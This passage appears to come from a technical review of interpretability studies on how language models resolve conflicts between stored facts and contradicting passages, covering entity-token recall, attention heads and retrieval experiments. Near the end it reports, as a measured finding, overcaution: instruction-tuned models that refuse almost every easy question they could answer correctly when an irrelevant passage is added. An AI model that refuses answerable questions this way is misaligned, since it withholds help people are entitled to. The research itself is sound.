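The rates also depend on the wording of the question. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 language models on false statements about capitals and other facts. In Qwen3 14B, replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. Paraselli and colleagues used the same template for names and pictures, so wording can't easily account for the gap between the two, but another template might give quite different percentages.

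### Overwriting or suppression

To find out what happens inside the models, Paraselli and colleagues measured which answer each one favoured:

$$M = \log P(\text{memory answer}) - \log P(\text{context answer})$$

If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.1 and Rome 0.8, the margin is $\ln(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.1$. A positive margin means the model favours memory. The tests used Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Ministral 3 8B, with questions about countries, artists and occupations, which had shown the largest gaps.

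They first removed the MLP outputs at the entity tokens, five consecutive layers at a time. For a pictured entity, these tokens are the pieces of the image. Removing early MLPs moved the margin for pictured entities strongly towards the context answer in Gemma and Qwen. In Ministral, the largest shift came from removing the MLPs in layers 9 to 14. The margin for named entities changed much less. So when the passage contradicts the memory answer, the MLPs at the entity tokens promote that answer for a picture but contribute little to it for a name.

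The small contribution for names could be due to overwriting or suppression. In overwriting, recall at a named entity is weak to begin with, and attention writes the context answer over it. In suppression, recall would normally be strong, but information from the passage changes what the MLPs compute. The two are hard to tell apart because attention adds information from the passage to the residual stream at the entity token, and the MLPs take that stream as input. The information can affect the answer directly or by changing what the MLPs add.

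Paraselli and colleagues separated the two routes by comparing three runs:

| Run | Can the entity tokens attend to the passage? | MLP outputs at the entity tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | Computed as usual |
| Masked | No, in layers 0 to $k$ | Computed from the masked states |
| Control | No, in layers 0 to $k$ | Copied from the intact run |

They repeated the comparison for every cutoff $k$. In all of the runs, the question and the last prompt token could still attend to the passage. The change in margin splits into two parts:

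$$M_{\text{masked}} - M_{\text{intact}} = \underbrace{(M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{intact}})}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{masked}} - M_{\text{control}})}_{\text{through the MLPs}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin is −4 in the intact run and +1 after masking. If attention had been writing Rome into "Tower", masking removes Rome from both the masked run and the control. Copying the MLP outputs from the intact run can't restore it, so the control margin should stay near +1. If the passage had been suppressing recall, the copied MLP outputs still reflect that suppression, so the control margin should return to about −4.

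For named entities, masking moved the margin a long way towards memory in all three models, and copying the MLP outputs undid most of the shift, which supports the idea that the passage suppresses recall at the entity tokens. The last prompt token, which produces the answer, could still attend to "Rome" when "Tower" couldn't, so its access to the passage wasn't enough to keep the margin where it had been.

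For pictured entities, copying the MLP outputs and masking both had little effect, because the passage had hardly affected recall at the image tokens.

The control alone doesn't quite establish suppression, because the copied outputs could lower the margin either by promoting Paris less or by promoting Rome more. The earlier ablation is evidence against the second. If the MLPs at a named entity were promoting Rome, removing them should have moved the margin clearly towards Paris, but the margin changed little. Still, other parts of a model often compensate for what is removed, and removing MLPs five layers at a time could miss a contribution spread over many more layers.

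In many cases the shift towards memory peaked when the mask reached the middle layers, then shrank slightly as it covered later ones. Late attention to the passage therefore seems to help the memory answer a little. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the model also recalls facts about the entity where the passage mentions it. This is plausible because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Their building texts give the architect, then the year, then the country, and name the building at the start of each sentence. All three mentions come before the false country, so it can't suppress recall of the true one at those tokens. The "Tower" in the question may later pick up Paris from these mentions, even though the passage places the building in Rome.

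Two further tests fit this account. In Gemma 3 27B, which has almost no gap, masking shifted the margin towards memory for both pictures and names, as expected if the passage suppresses recall in both cases. For birth years, removing the MLPs didn't favour the context answer with either kind of prompt. These MLPs apparently don't promote the birth year, which would explain why names and pictures give the same result.

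### Slow recognition or a poor match?

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to the several layers the model needs to turn image tokens into something that resembles the entity's name. By then, the early MLPs have already recalled the fact. They tested this explanation with back-patching. They ran the model without a conflicting passage, took the image tokens' hidden states from a layer in the second half, and inserted them at the first layer of a run with the conflict, so that the image was already processed when that run began. As they took the states from deeper layers, the rate of memory answers fell until it was close to the rate for names. Gemma reached that level with states from much earlier layers than Ministral did.

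This is good evidence that the form of the image states matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A late state inserted at the first layer is unlike anything the early MLPs normally receive. They might fail to recall the fact for that reason alone, and the model would then answer from the passage because it had no recalled fact to use instead. It would be useful to test whether the model can still recall the fact from back-patched states when there is no passage.

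The timing account has a more direct problem. Its main source for slow recognition, *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), compared how language models recall facts from names and from pictures. In three models of the LLaVA family, probes could identify the pictured object only from the middle layers onwards, and the early MLPs contributed little to recall. But in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, two of the models that Paraselli and colleagues studied, probes did well at every layer, and the early MLPs contributed to recall for pictures just as they did for names. Gemma 3 12B answered 40% of factual questions correctly whether the subject was named or pictured. The model with the 80-point gap is therefore one that Venhoff and colleagues found to recognise pictures quickly.

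The findings may be compatible, since the probes only had to distinguish 50 kinds of object, which is easier than identifying a particular building. The early MLPs might also respond to a picture of the Eiffel Tower before its hidden state resembles that of the words "Eiffel Tower". They could then recall Paris at once, while attention would still fail to connect the picture with a passage that uses the name. In that case, the passage's effect would depend on how well the entity matches it in early layers, and slow recognition is only one reason for a poor match.

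Another experiment by Paraselli and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the name in the passage with a picture, so that the text made its false claim about "the person pictured" or the entity pictured. Memory answers became more common in all three models when the question named the entity. They became less common when the question used the same picture as the passage, and this effect weakened with a different picture of the same entity. Two copies of one picture should take equally long to recognise, so slow recognition alone wouldn't predict that they suppress recall so well, but they do match perfectly from the first layer. In Gemma and Qwen, the roles of the early MLPs also reversed, and removing them now moved the margin strongly towards the context answer when the question used a name.

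Asking the models to reason in writing didn't close the gap, even though the instructions required them to write the entity's name first. The gap was 27 points in Qwen, 16 in Gemma and 31 in Ministral. This may be because later tokens continue to read the recalled fact from the image tokens, which are still in the prompt. Without that, a name the model writes after the passage should in principle be as open to suppression as any other.

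### An early effect and a late answer

Fouilhé and colleagues studied conflicts at the last position of the prompt. They converted the hidden state after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the final one. In every model family, the memory and context answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The masking experiments show that the outcome can depend on what happened at the entity token much earlier, so late separation at the last position doesn't mean that merging starts late. Zhao and colleagues' probes left open whether a conflict that isn't yet readable at the last prompt token might already be affecting earlier tokens. The masking experiments suggest that it can, at least in the models that Paraselli and colleagues tested.

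The entity token matters only in early and middle layers. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) used prompts without passages and swapped hidden states between questions that asked for the same relation of different entities. In early and middle layers, swapping the entity token's state made the model answer for the other entity 90–100% of the time, while swapping the last token's state did so in about 2.4% of cases. In late layers, the success rates were 2–4% at the entity token and 88–97% at the last token. The last token has taken over by then, so a passage that changes the entity token's state in late layers is too late to affect the answer through that token.

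In *Racing Thoughts* (2024), Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun describe the same constraint as a race between two processes. One updates the entity token with information from earlier text, and the other lets the question's tokens read from the entity token. If the question's tokens read it before it is updated, the model is more likely to answer wrongly. Their hypothesis concerns text alone, so the problem is not limited to pictures.

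These results support the first step of the merging-order claim, that a passage changes what the model recalls at "Tower" in early layers. They don't show that the model is merging single tokens at that point. For the passage to suppress Paris, "Tower" presumably has to receive more than the word "Rome", since otherwise any mention of Rome would suppress it. The information probably already links Rome with the Eiffel Tower and with being located somewhere, which is most of what the sentence conveys. Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention to the whole passage at once, so their results can't show which of its tokens supplied this information. Blocking attention only to "Rome", or only to the full stop, would be a way to find out. The researchers also didn't test whether separate sentence and passage stages follow.

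The sources also compete at tokens other than the entity. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) added steering vectors to the hidden states of three models to push them towards either copying from the context or recalling the stored fact. Inducing copying was easy and worked at various points in the input. Inducing recall was more fragile and depended strongly on intervening at the answer word in the context, the equivalent of "Rome". So strengthening Paris at "Tower" may not be enough if the model can still copy "Rome" directly.

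### When the question comes first

Paraselli and colleagues always placed the passage before the entity, and suppression at the entity token depends on this order. When the question comes first, its "Tower" token can't attend to "Rome" in the passage that follows, so the MLPs there recall Paris without suppression, and the model has to combine the two sources at later tokens. The same happens when a user mentions the Eiffel Tower in conversation and the system retrieves the passage a turn later.

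Models would therefore probably answer from memory more often when the question comes first, but Paraselli and colleagues didn't test that order. The nearest evidence comes from Ok and Lee, who gave ten models a question with five retrieved passages, only one of which contained the answer. Putting the question before the passages lowered the score for overlap with the correct answer by 15.14 points out of 100. The passages didn't contradict anything the models knew, so the drop shows only that the models used them less well. In Ok and Lee's multiple-choice tests, repeating the answer options after the text recovered 8.2 points. Repeating the question after the passages might help similarly by giving the model a second "Tower" token that can attend to "Rome". But the first "Tower" would still encode Paris, and later tokens could still attend to it.

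## Attention heads: how the two answers travel through the network

In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the early MLP layers recall Paris at "Tower", and the passage supplies Rome. Neither can become the answer until attention heads bring it to the last prompt token. Researchers disagree about whether different heads bring Paris and Rome or the same heads bring both. The dispute matters for the merging-order claim because answers that travel by separate routes are unlikely to merge along the way.

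Mamba, a network without attention heads, carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of attention models trained on the same data, using texts that planted a false fact. With texts of 31 lines, Mamba models gave their stored answer on 20–68% of the conflict items, while Pythia models did so on at most 4.2%. Attention seems to matter a great deal for getting a fact out of a passage, though the two designs differ in other ways too.

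### A probe that can look for any entity

An ordinary linear probe can only output labels that the experimenter chose before training it. Ju and colleagues' probes, for example, could distinguish four passwords but could not have identified a fifth. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) trained a probe to detect whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. It scored up to 0.96 out of 1 and relied mostly on layers in the middle and upper middle of the network. But it has only two labels, so it can't show that a hidden state contains Rome, or both Rome and Paris.

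Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, built an entity-aware probe to get around this. (They are a different group from the Zhao and Du who probed the last prompt token for conflict.) They insert special tokens that mark the entity they want to look for, so the target becomes part of the probe's input:

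$$\text{ordinary probe: } P(\text{label} \mid h) \qquad\qquad \text{entity-aware probe: } P(\text{present} \mid h, e)$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state and $e$ is the marked entity. One trained probe can then test for Rome, Paris or a town that wasn't in its training data.

The language model has never seen these markers, so Zhao, Yang and colleagues also train a small change to its weights, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) update. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, a rank-8 update is

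$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times 8},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{8 \times d}$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. With $d = 4{,}096$, the original matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers and the update contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The update can change the matrix's output along only eight directions, whatever the input. The small size is useful because a large update might learn facts of its own, and the probe's output would then reflect those facts instead of what the hidden state contains.

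Zhao, Yang and colleagues checked the probe in an attribution experiment before using it on conflicts. They report that it accurately detected information about entities specified on the spot, even in complex hidden states. The most useful control would be a plausible entity that is absent. If the passage mentions Rome and the markers specify Milan, a probe that detects only "some Italian city" would wrongly indicate that Milan is present. The paper's abstract describes the routes that knowledge takes but doesn't give models, layers or effect sizes.

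### Two answers that both survive

With this probe, Zhao, Yang and colleagues traced entity flow, their term for the movement of information about an entity between tokens and up through the layers. They found that distinct sets of attention heads carry contextual and parametric knowledge, and that competition for attention happens only within each kind.

Competition arises because a head's weights add up to one. If $s_j$ is the score a head gives to position $j$, the weight on that position is

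$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

so a higher score for one position takes weight from all the others. Suppose a second passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Milan. A head that fetches cities from passages now has to divide its attention between "Rome" and "Milan", and each gets less than it would alone. If a different head fetches Paris from "Tower", its weights add up to one separately, and the second passage takes nothing from Paris.

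They also found that both conflicting answers remain present across the layers, while knowledge from sources that agree builds up gradually, and the amount that builds up determines how much that knowledge influences the output. To see how this could work, suppose, with invented numbers, that memory adds 2 to the score for Paris and the passage adds 3 to the score for Rome. Rome wins by 1, but the 2 for Paris is still there. If the passage had said Paris, the two contributions would have totaled 5. One would expect a residual stream to behave this way unless some layer actively cancels the losing answer.

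Both answers persist, which is evidence against a strict version of the merging-order claim. If a model resolved the conflict first for tokens, then for sentences and then for passages, the losing answer should fade at the stage that resolved it. Instead, it seems to remain until the end and lose because its signal is weaker. But the probe detects only whether an answer is present, and the model may no longer be using the "Paris" that the probe finds in a late layer.

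*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) uses a two-dimensional subspace so that stored and contextual knowledge can vary separately. On a single scale from "memory" to "context", a state with a lot of both would look the same as a state with neither.

Boer and colleagues summarise the entity-flow results as two signals that coexist without directly suppressing each other. This is harder to reconcile with Paraselli and colleagues' finding that a passage suppresses recall at the entity token. Both can be true if the passage weakens the Paris signal at "Tower" and separate heads then carry what remains. In that case, the lack of suppression would apply to how the heads carry the two answers, but not to the earlier recall.

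### Heads that favour one source

The idea of separate heads is older than the entity-aware probe. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" Each passage was a single sentence, and they kept only questions that the model answered correctly from memory. The model they studied most closely was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads.

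They blocked attention from the last prompt token to one part of the prompt at a time. In the early to middle layers, the last token relied on the question's relation ("capital") and, slightly later, on its subject ("France"). The answers arrived mainly in layers 24 to 48, the upper half of the network. When the model answered Paris, blocking attention to "Rome" made Paris more likely, as expected, but blocking attention to "France" in the passage made it less likely. The false sentence was therefore helping the model recall the correct answer, as Paraselli and colleagues suspected their own passages did.

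Jin and colleagues classified heads by measuring how sensitive each answer was to each head's output and subtracting one sensitivity from the other. They called the 5% of heads that most favoured the stored answer "memory heads" and the 5% that most favoured the passage's answer "context heads". GPT-2 XL has 60 of each, and both kinds are in the middle and late layers. When the researchers translated the heads' outputs into words, memory heads produced the stored answer far more often, and context heads the passage's answer. Across eight models, removing heads that worked against memory raised the share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7% on average.

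One of their experiments also bears on whether agreeing sources add up. With only the false sentence in the prompt, GPT-2 XL gave the stored answer 59.2% of the time. Adding a true sentence raised this to 97.6%. The blocking experiment suggested that the model was now copying Paris from the true sentence and no longer extracting it from the subject, so the increase may not come from the two sources adding up. Either the passage had replaced memory as the source, or the model could get the same word from both and lose one without much effect.

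Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, mapped heads in three newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Their attribution method starts from the score of an answer and works backwards through the network, giving each head a share of the credit, $R_h$. They scored each head by

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{false passage}}\big[R_h(\text{passage's answer})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no passage}}\big[R_h(\text{correct answer})\big]$$

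The researchers call the 100 highest-scoring heads in-context heads and the 100 lowest-scoring heads parametric heads (Llama has 1,024 heads). Removing 100 heads of the relevant kind cut recall (how much of the expected answer appears in the reply) by 44–69%, while removing random heads had little effect. Heads they found with one set of questions also mattered on another.

Removing parametric heads had little effect when the prompt contained a passage, and slightly increased the model's use of false passages. Removing in-context heads made answers worse even when there was no passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by splitting in-context heads into task heads, which read the question, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer from the passage. Task heads have the most influence in the middle layers, and retrieval heads in deeper ones. Only the retrieval heads would copy Rome,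 so a label like "context head" can cover two different jobs.

They also tested what parametric heads carry. They recorded these heads' outputs on an unfinished sentence such as "Albert Einstein was born on", then inserted them into the model as it processed a question about Mike Tyson's occupation. If the heads carry facts about Einstein, the model should answer "physicist". In Llama, recall of the transplanted fact was 38.8%, compared with 6.7% when the outputs came from random heads. The heads evidently carry information about the entity beyond what the sentence asks for, though most transplants failed. Transplanting task heads' outputs worked much better, at 94.8%.

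Both studies subtract one score from another for each head and keep only the heads at the extremes, which guarantees two separate groups. A head that contributes heavily to both answers would score close to zero and be left out of both groups. The experiments therefore show that some heads strongly favour one source, but not that heads contributing to both answers are rare.

### Heads that change sides

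Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the passage changes. They asked a 26-layer Gemma model for capital cities under three conditions: with no passage, with one contradicting sentence, and with a coherent paragraph supporting the wrong answer. They then removed components and measured how the probability of each answer changed:

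$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid x,\ \text{component removed}) - P(y \mid x)\big]$$

Removing almost any component made the stored answer less likely without a passage but more likely with the paragraph. Removing a layer raised the stored answer's probability in all three conditions for only six of the 26 attention layers and one of the 26 MLP layers.

Individual heads were inconsistent too. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the passage's answer in the one-sentence condition. Each cell gives the change in probability for the passage's answer, then for the stored answer.

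| Removed head | One contradicting sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 / −0.03 | +0.04 / −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 / −0.04 | +0.08 / −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 / −0.08 | −0.17 / +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 / −0.03 | −0.13 / +0.07 |

In the one-sentence condition, all four heads helped the stored answer, so they are memory heads in Jin and colleagues' sense. Li and colleagues call them context heads because removing them helps the context. With the paragraph, two of the four helped the passage. These heads are between about 30% and 60% of the way up the network, so some are lower than the layers where GPT-2 XL extracts its answers.

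Li and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that influential heads contribute to both memory and context, and the input determines which contribution is larger. Four heads are a small sample, and because they were chosen for their large effects in one condition, their effects would be expected to shrink in another. But shrinkage can't explain a change of sign, from +0.13 to −0.17.

The reversal still doesn't show that one head carries Paris and Rome at the same time. A head that always reads "Tower" will pass on whatever "Tower" contains, which may be mostly Paris after one false sentence and mostly Rome after a persuasive paragraph. The head's effect would then reverse even though its function stayed the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a component's influence depends on the output of earlier layers. Removing a head also changes the input to every layer above it, so the numbers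 in the table include the resulting changes in later components.

Those reactions can be large. In the paragraph condition, the stored answer's probability started at 0.03. Intervening on the most helpful component raised it to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changes that help individually can therefore work against each other. Li and colleagues also show mathematically, for a simplified model, that ordinary training encourages heads that contribute to both sources. Superposition in the strict sense is therefore possible, but it is less clear how much of it exists in real models.

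Fouilhé and colleagues conclude from these reversals that the labels in the earlier literature don't generalise well. That seems right for labels based on one type of prompt. A head can act as a memory head when the prompt contains a single false sentence, but not when it contains a page of retrieved text.

### Delivering Paris or blocking Rome

A head can also favour Paris without carrying that answer, by lowering Rome's score. The model outputs the higher-scoring answer, so this works as well as raising Paris's score, and measuring only the difference between the two scores can't distinguish these effects.

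*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied heads that support the stored answer. Each prompt began with "Redefine:" and a false statement, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, then repeated the statement without its last word for the model to complete. When the researchers increased the attention that a few of these heads paid to the false word, the share of correct answers rose to about 50% in both GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. Their explanation is that these heads suppress the copying of the false word, so more attention to "Indonesian" makes it a less likely answer.

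Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated this work with 10,000 prompts per model and reproduced most of its results. GPT-2 gave the most correct answers when they multiplied the attention by 10. Ortu and colleagues had reported 5 as the best setting, but the two gave similar results. Stronger settings made the models unstable and produced answers that were neither the fact nor the falsehood. The heads they focused on are in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers and roughly 55% to 70% of the way through Pythia's 32.

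Campregher and colleagues then asked whether these heads suppress only words that contradict memory, or any word the model might copy. They tested this with prompts that state a true fact, where strengthening the heads should make a true word like "English" less likely only if they suppress copying in general. The evidence favoured general suppression, since strengthening the heads also inhibited correct facts. Such a head therefore helps the model answer Paris only because the passage says Rome, and would make Paris less likely if the passage said Paris.

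This weakens the case for calling a head a memory head just because strengthening it makes memory answers more common. Jin and colleagues have better evidence, because they found the stored answer in their memory heads' outputs. Kahardipraja and colleagues count only positive contributions to an answer, so their method isn't designed to find heads that work by suppression. A complete map would also need a category for these heads.

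Campregher and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with nine alternatives, including "Repeat" and "Pretend the following is true". The important heads in GPT-2 each kept supporting the same answer, although the strength of their support varied somewhat. This is consistent with the reversals Li and colleagues found, which came from replacing a sentence with a paragraph of evidence. The amount of text about the wrong answer may matter more than how the prompt introduces it.

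The subject of the question does seem to matter. Campregher and colleagues found that the heads' effects depended on the type of fact, and that heads in the larger model were more specialised. Jin and colleagues concluded instead that their heads are universal, because heads found using capital cities also worked for other relations, but in GPT-2 XL the transfer was only partial. Removing the heads that opposed memory raised memory answers from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents.

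*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) points to a similar mixture in a different kind of conflict, where worked examples in the prompt contradict one another. In Qwen3 4B, two tasks shared 10 of the 20 late-layer heads most susceptible to the misleading examples. The tasks shared only 4 of the top 20 heads in another group, the heads that affected how the model allocated attention to the conflicting evidence.

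### Rome and Paris through the layers

When the prompt contains no passage, Paris follows the standard route for recalled facts. *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a causal trace of an Eiffel Tower prompt with the usual early and late sites. The early one is at the last token of "Eiffel", around layers 10 to 20, and the late one is at the final token, from about layer 30 onwards. Some attention heads must carry Paris from the first site to the second. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified such heads in Gemma 2 2B, including one in layer 18 and one in layer 20. They attend more strongly to the entity's last token when the model can recall facts about the entity.

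Rome has a shorter route. As He, Liu and colleagues found with invented friends' names, late heads can copy a name directly from where it stands, while the words around it mainly help the model to find it. Adding the conflict gives the following picture:

| Part of the network | Separate heads | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | MLPs add Paris at "Tower", but less than usual because "Tower" has attended to the passage | The same |
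| Middle layers | Heads bring the request for a city to the last prompt token | The same |
| Middle to late layers | Memory heads bring Paris from "Tower", and other heads bring Rome from the passage | The same heads bring some Paris and some Rome, and a more persuasive passage shifts the mixture towards Rome |
| Last layers | Both answers are present, and the larger total wins | The same |

The two accounts disagree only about the third row, and even there they put the transport at similar depths. Neither includes a stage where the model settles the conflict for a sentence before moving on to the passage.

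An experiment could separate them by changing the entity and the passage's answer independently. Let $z_h(\text{entity}, \text{city})$ be what head $h$ adds at the last prompt token when the passage places that entity in that city. Let $u_{\text{Paris}}$ and $u_{\text{Rome}}$ be the vectors that turn a hidden state into scores for those two words. Then, ignoring the final normalisation,

$$m_h = u_{\text{Paris}} \cdot \big[z_h(\text{Eiffel Tower}, \text{Rome}) - z_h(\text{Big Ben}, \text{Rome})\big]$$

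$$c_h = u_{\text{Rome}} \cdot \big[z_h(\text{Eiffel Tower}, \text{Rome}) - z_h(\text{Eiffel Tower}, \text{Milan})\big]$$

Changing the entity to Big Ben changes what the model recalls but leaves Rome in the passage, so $m_h$ measures how much the head contributes to the answer Paris because of the entity. Changing Rome to Milan has little effect on recall, so $c_h$ measures how much the head contributes to the answer Rome because of the passage. If the heads are separate, each influential head should have one large value and one near zero. Under superposition, many heads should have large values for both. A head that suppresses copying would have a negative $c_h$.

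Jin and colleagues did something close to half of this. To choose which heads to remove, they replaced one head's output with its output from a prompt where an "unknown" token replaced the false city, and kept all the other heads fixed. But they measured the effect on the difference between the two answers, which combines delivering Rome with suppressing Paris, and they did not swap the entity.

The measurement is worth repeating with a full paragraph in place of the single sentence. A head might have a large $m_h$ and a $c_h$ near zero with the sentence, and the reverse with the paragraph. It would then carry a different answer with each prompt, which would explain Li and colleagues' reversals without any head carrying both answers at once.

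## Whole passages: relevant, distracting and random documents

The experiments on attention heads mostly used a single false sentence or a short paragraph. In practice, a retriever returns several passages, some containing the answer and others only resembling the question. Yeh and Li studied this more realistic setting, varying how useful the passages were. They examined only the hidden state of the last prompt token, so they acknowledge that their analysis leaves out whatever happens at the passages' own tokens.

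### Three kinds of passage

Yeh and Li took 200 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA (quiz questions), Natural Questions (real Google searches), PopQA (facts about lesser-known entities) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning). They tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next 80B. For each question, a retriever fetched 20 passages of 256 words from a collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens. GPT-5 then picked out two kinds of passage, and the researchers added a third:

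- A relevant passage contains the answer or a fact that supports it.
- A distracting passage resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it, and may point to a wrong answer.
- A random passage is one that the retriever fetched for a different question.

One question is who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. The relevant passage names Jimi Hendrix, the distracting one mentions Monterey Pop and 1967 but not Hendrix, and the random one is about film casting. The distracting category includes both passages that create a knowledge conflict, such as one crediting the wrong guitarist, and passages that only add noise, such as one about the festival's line-up. The results average over both.

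The researchers also asked each model every question without any passage. They called a question easy for a model if it answered correctly and hard if it didn't. Qwen3-Next graded all the answers, including its own. It marked 152 of its own answers to the 200 PopQA questions correct, compared with 93 for Llama 4 and 66 for Gemma. Its grading may have been biased toward its own answers, although it disagreed with a human in only one of 50 checks.

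In the main experiments, each prompt contained no passage, one passage, or four. Each set of four combined one relevant passage with either three distracting or three random ones, in shuffled order.

### What separates at which layer

Yeh and Li plotted the hidden states in two dimensions with PCA. For Llama 4 on TriviaQA, they describe this sequence:

| Layer | Hidden states at the last prompt token |
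|---|---|
| 12 | States with relevant, distracting and random passages largely overlap, and states without a passage are far from all of them |
| 23 | States with random passages form their own cluster |
| 35 | Relevant and distracting passages, mixed until about here, begin to separate, but never do so completely |
| 46 | States with a relevant passage have moved close to those without a passage |

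The four layers are almost evenly spaced, so they are probably just the depths the researchers chose to plot. Random passages could have separated at any layer from 13 to 23.

This sequence runs from a coarse distinction, whether the passage is about the right subject, to a finer one, whether it contains evidence. It doesn't show the model combining larger and larger pieces of text, because the comparison is between whole passages at every layer. A model could reject the passage about film casting based on a few words.

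Yeh and Li backed up most of the plots with linear probes. They reduced the states to 16 dimensions, scaled each to length 1, and trained a probe to distinguish two kinds of prompt. In an early layer, the probe distinguished relevant from random passages with 49–63% accuracy in Gemma, 62–70% in Llama 4 and 64–77% in Qwen3-Next, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers count this as low separability, but the states in Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next already differ slightly between the two kinds of passage.

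None of the probes compared relevant with distracting passages, so the plots are the only evidence for that part of the sequence. The models' answers suggest that the plots understate the difference. On easy TriviaQA questions, Gemma was right 90.4% of the time with a relevant passage and 8.5% with a distracting one. The network must therefore distinguish the two quite well, even if the difference lies mostly outside the two plotted dimensions or emerges only after the first word of the answer.

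### Drift and refusal

Yeh and Li measured how far a passage moves the last layer's hidden state from where it was without a passage, which they call drift. Random passages caused the most drift, and relevant passages caused only a little. One might expect the opposite, since a relevant passage brings useful information. The models were much more likely to refuse to answer when drift was large.

Comparing two versions of Gemma 3 27B shows the link with refusal most clearly. The base model was trained only to predict text, while the instruction-tuned model was also trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. Each cell below gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and refusals on TriviaQA.

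| Questions and passage | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, relevant | 92.4 / 4.2 / 3.4 | 90.4 / 6.5 / 3.1 |
| Easy, distracting | 79.5 / 15.8 / 4.7 | 8.5 / 29.7 / 61.8 |
| Easy, random | 89.4 / 6.8 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 0.7 / 97.6 |
| Hard, relevant | 52.5 / 35.6 / 11.9 | 65.2 / 27.8 / 7.0 |
| Hard, distracting | 14.8 / 72.4 / 12.8 | 0.7 / 25.1 / 74.2 |
| Hard, random | 15.6 / 65.4 / 19.0 | 0 / 1.9 / 98.1 |

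The instruction-tuned model had answered all of the easy questions correctly without a passage. When given a page about film casting, it refused almost every time, even though nothing on the page contradicts the answer "Jimi Hendrix". The base model mostly ignored the page and answered from memory. With a random passage, the base version of Llama 4 still answered 91.0% of easy TriviaQA questions correctly, while the instruction-tuned version answered only 38.7% correctly and refused 58.8% of the time.

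Yeh and Li conclude that models internally recognise useless text and switch to a refusal mode. The base models' results suggest a narrower interpretation, because their final states hardly drifted when they received the same random passages. If the mismatch between the question and the passage had caused the drift, it should have appeared in both versions. The drift seems instead to reflect refusal, since the final state has to produce the first word of the response, and refusals and answers usually begin with different words. The separation at layer 23 could reflect either a detected mismatch or an early stage of refusal, and the plots don't show which.

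Refusals also complicate the error rates. Yeh and Li point out that instruction-tuned models sometimes gave more wrong answers with a relevant passage than with a distracting one, and suggest that the passage may compete with weak stored knowledge. On hard TriviaQA questions, Gemma's rates were 27.8% and 25.1%. But Gemma refused 74.2% of the time with a distracting passage and only 7.0% with a relevant one. Among the questions it did answer, the share of wrong answers was

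$$\frac{27.8}{65.2+27.8} \approx 30\% \text{ (relevant)}, \qquad \frac{25.1}{0.7+25.1} \approx 97\% \text{ (distracting)}$$

so in this case the higher error rate comes from answering more often, and competition isn't needed to explain it.

### One relevant passage among four

When a prompt contained one relevant passage and three others, the final states stayed close to those produced by the relevant passage alone. Accuracy was also similar. On easy TriviaQA questions, Gemma scored 90.4% with the relevant passage alone, 82.6% when three distracting passages were added, and 87.7% when three random ones were added. It scored 8.4% with only a distracting passage and 1.7% with only a random one. Yeh and Li describe the relevant passage as an anchor for the model's internal state.

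The anchor holds better in some conditions than in others. Averaging their figures over the three models and four datasets gives the following drops in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the relevant passage alone:

| Added passages | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three random | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Three distracting | 5.5 | 13.7 |

Random passages therefore do little harm once the answer is in the prompt, and some scores rose. Distracting passages do more harm when the model can't answer from memory. All 12 scores for hard questions fell by 8 to 24 points. Some of these scores are based on few questions, though. The largest drop, for Qwen3-Next on PopQA, is based on only 48.

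A probe on the hidden states had trouble distinguishing prompts with only a relevant passage from prompts that also had distracting ones, except on StrategyQA, where its accuracy was 98% for Gemma and 93% for Llama 4. StrategyQA questions need several facts, so distracting passages may have more influence when only one passage is relevant.

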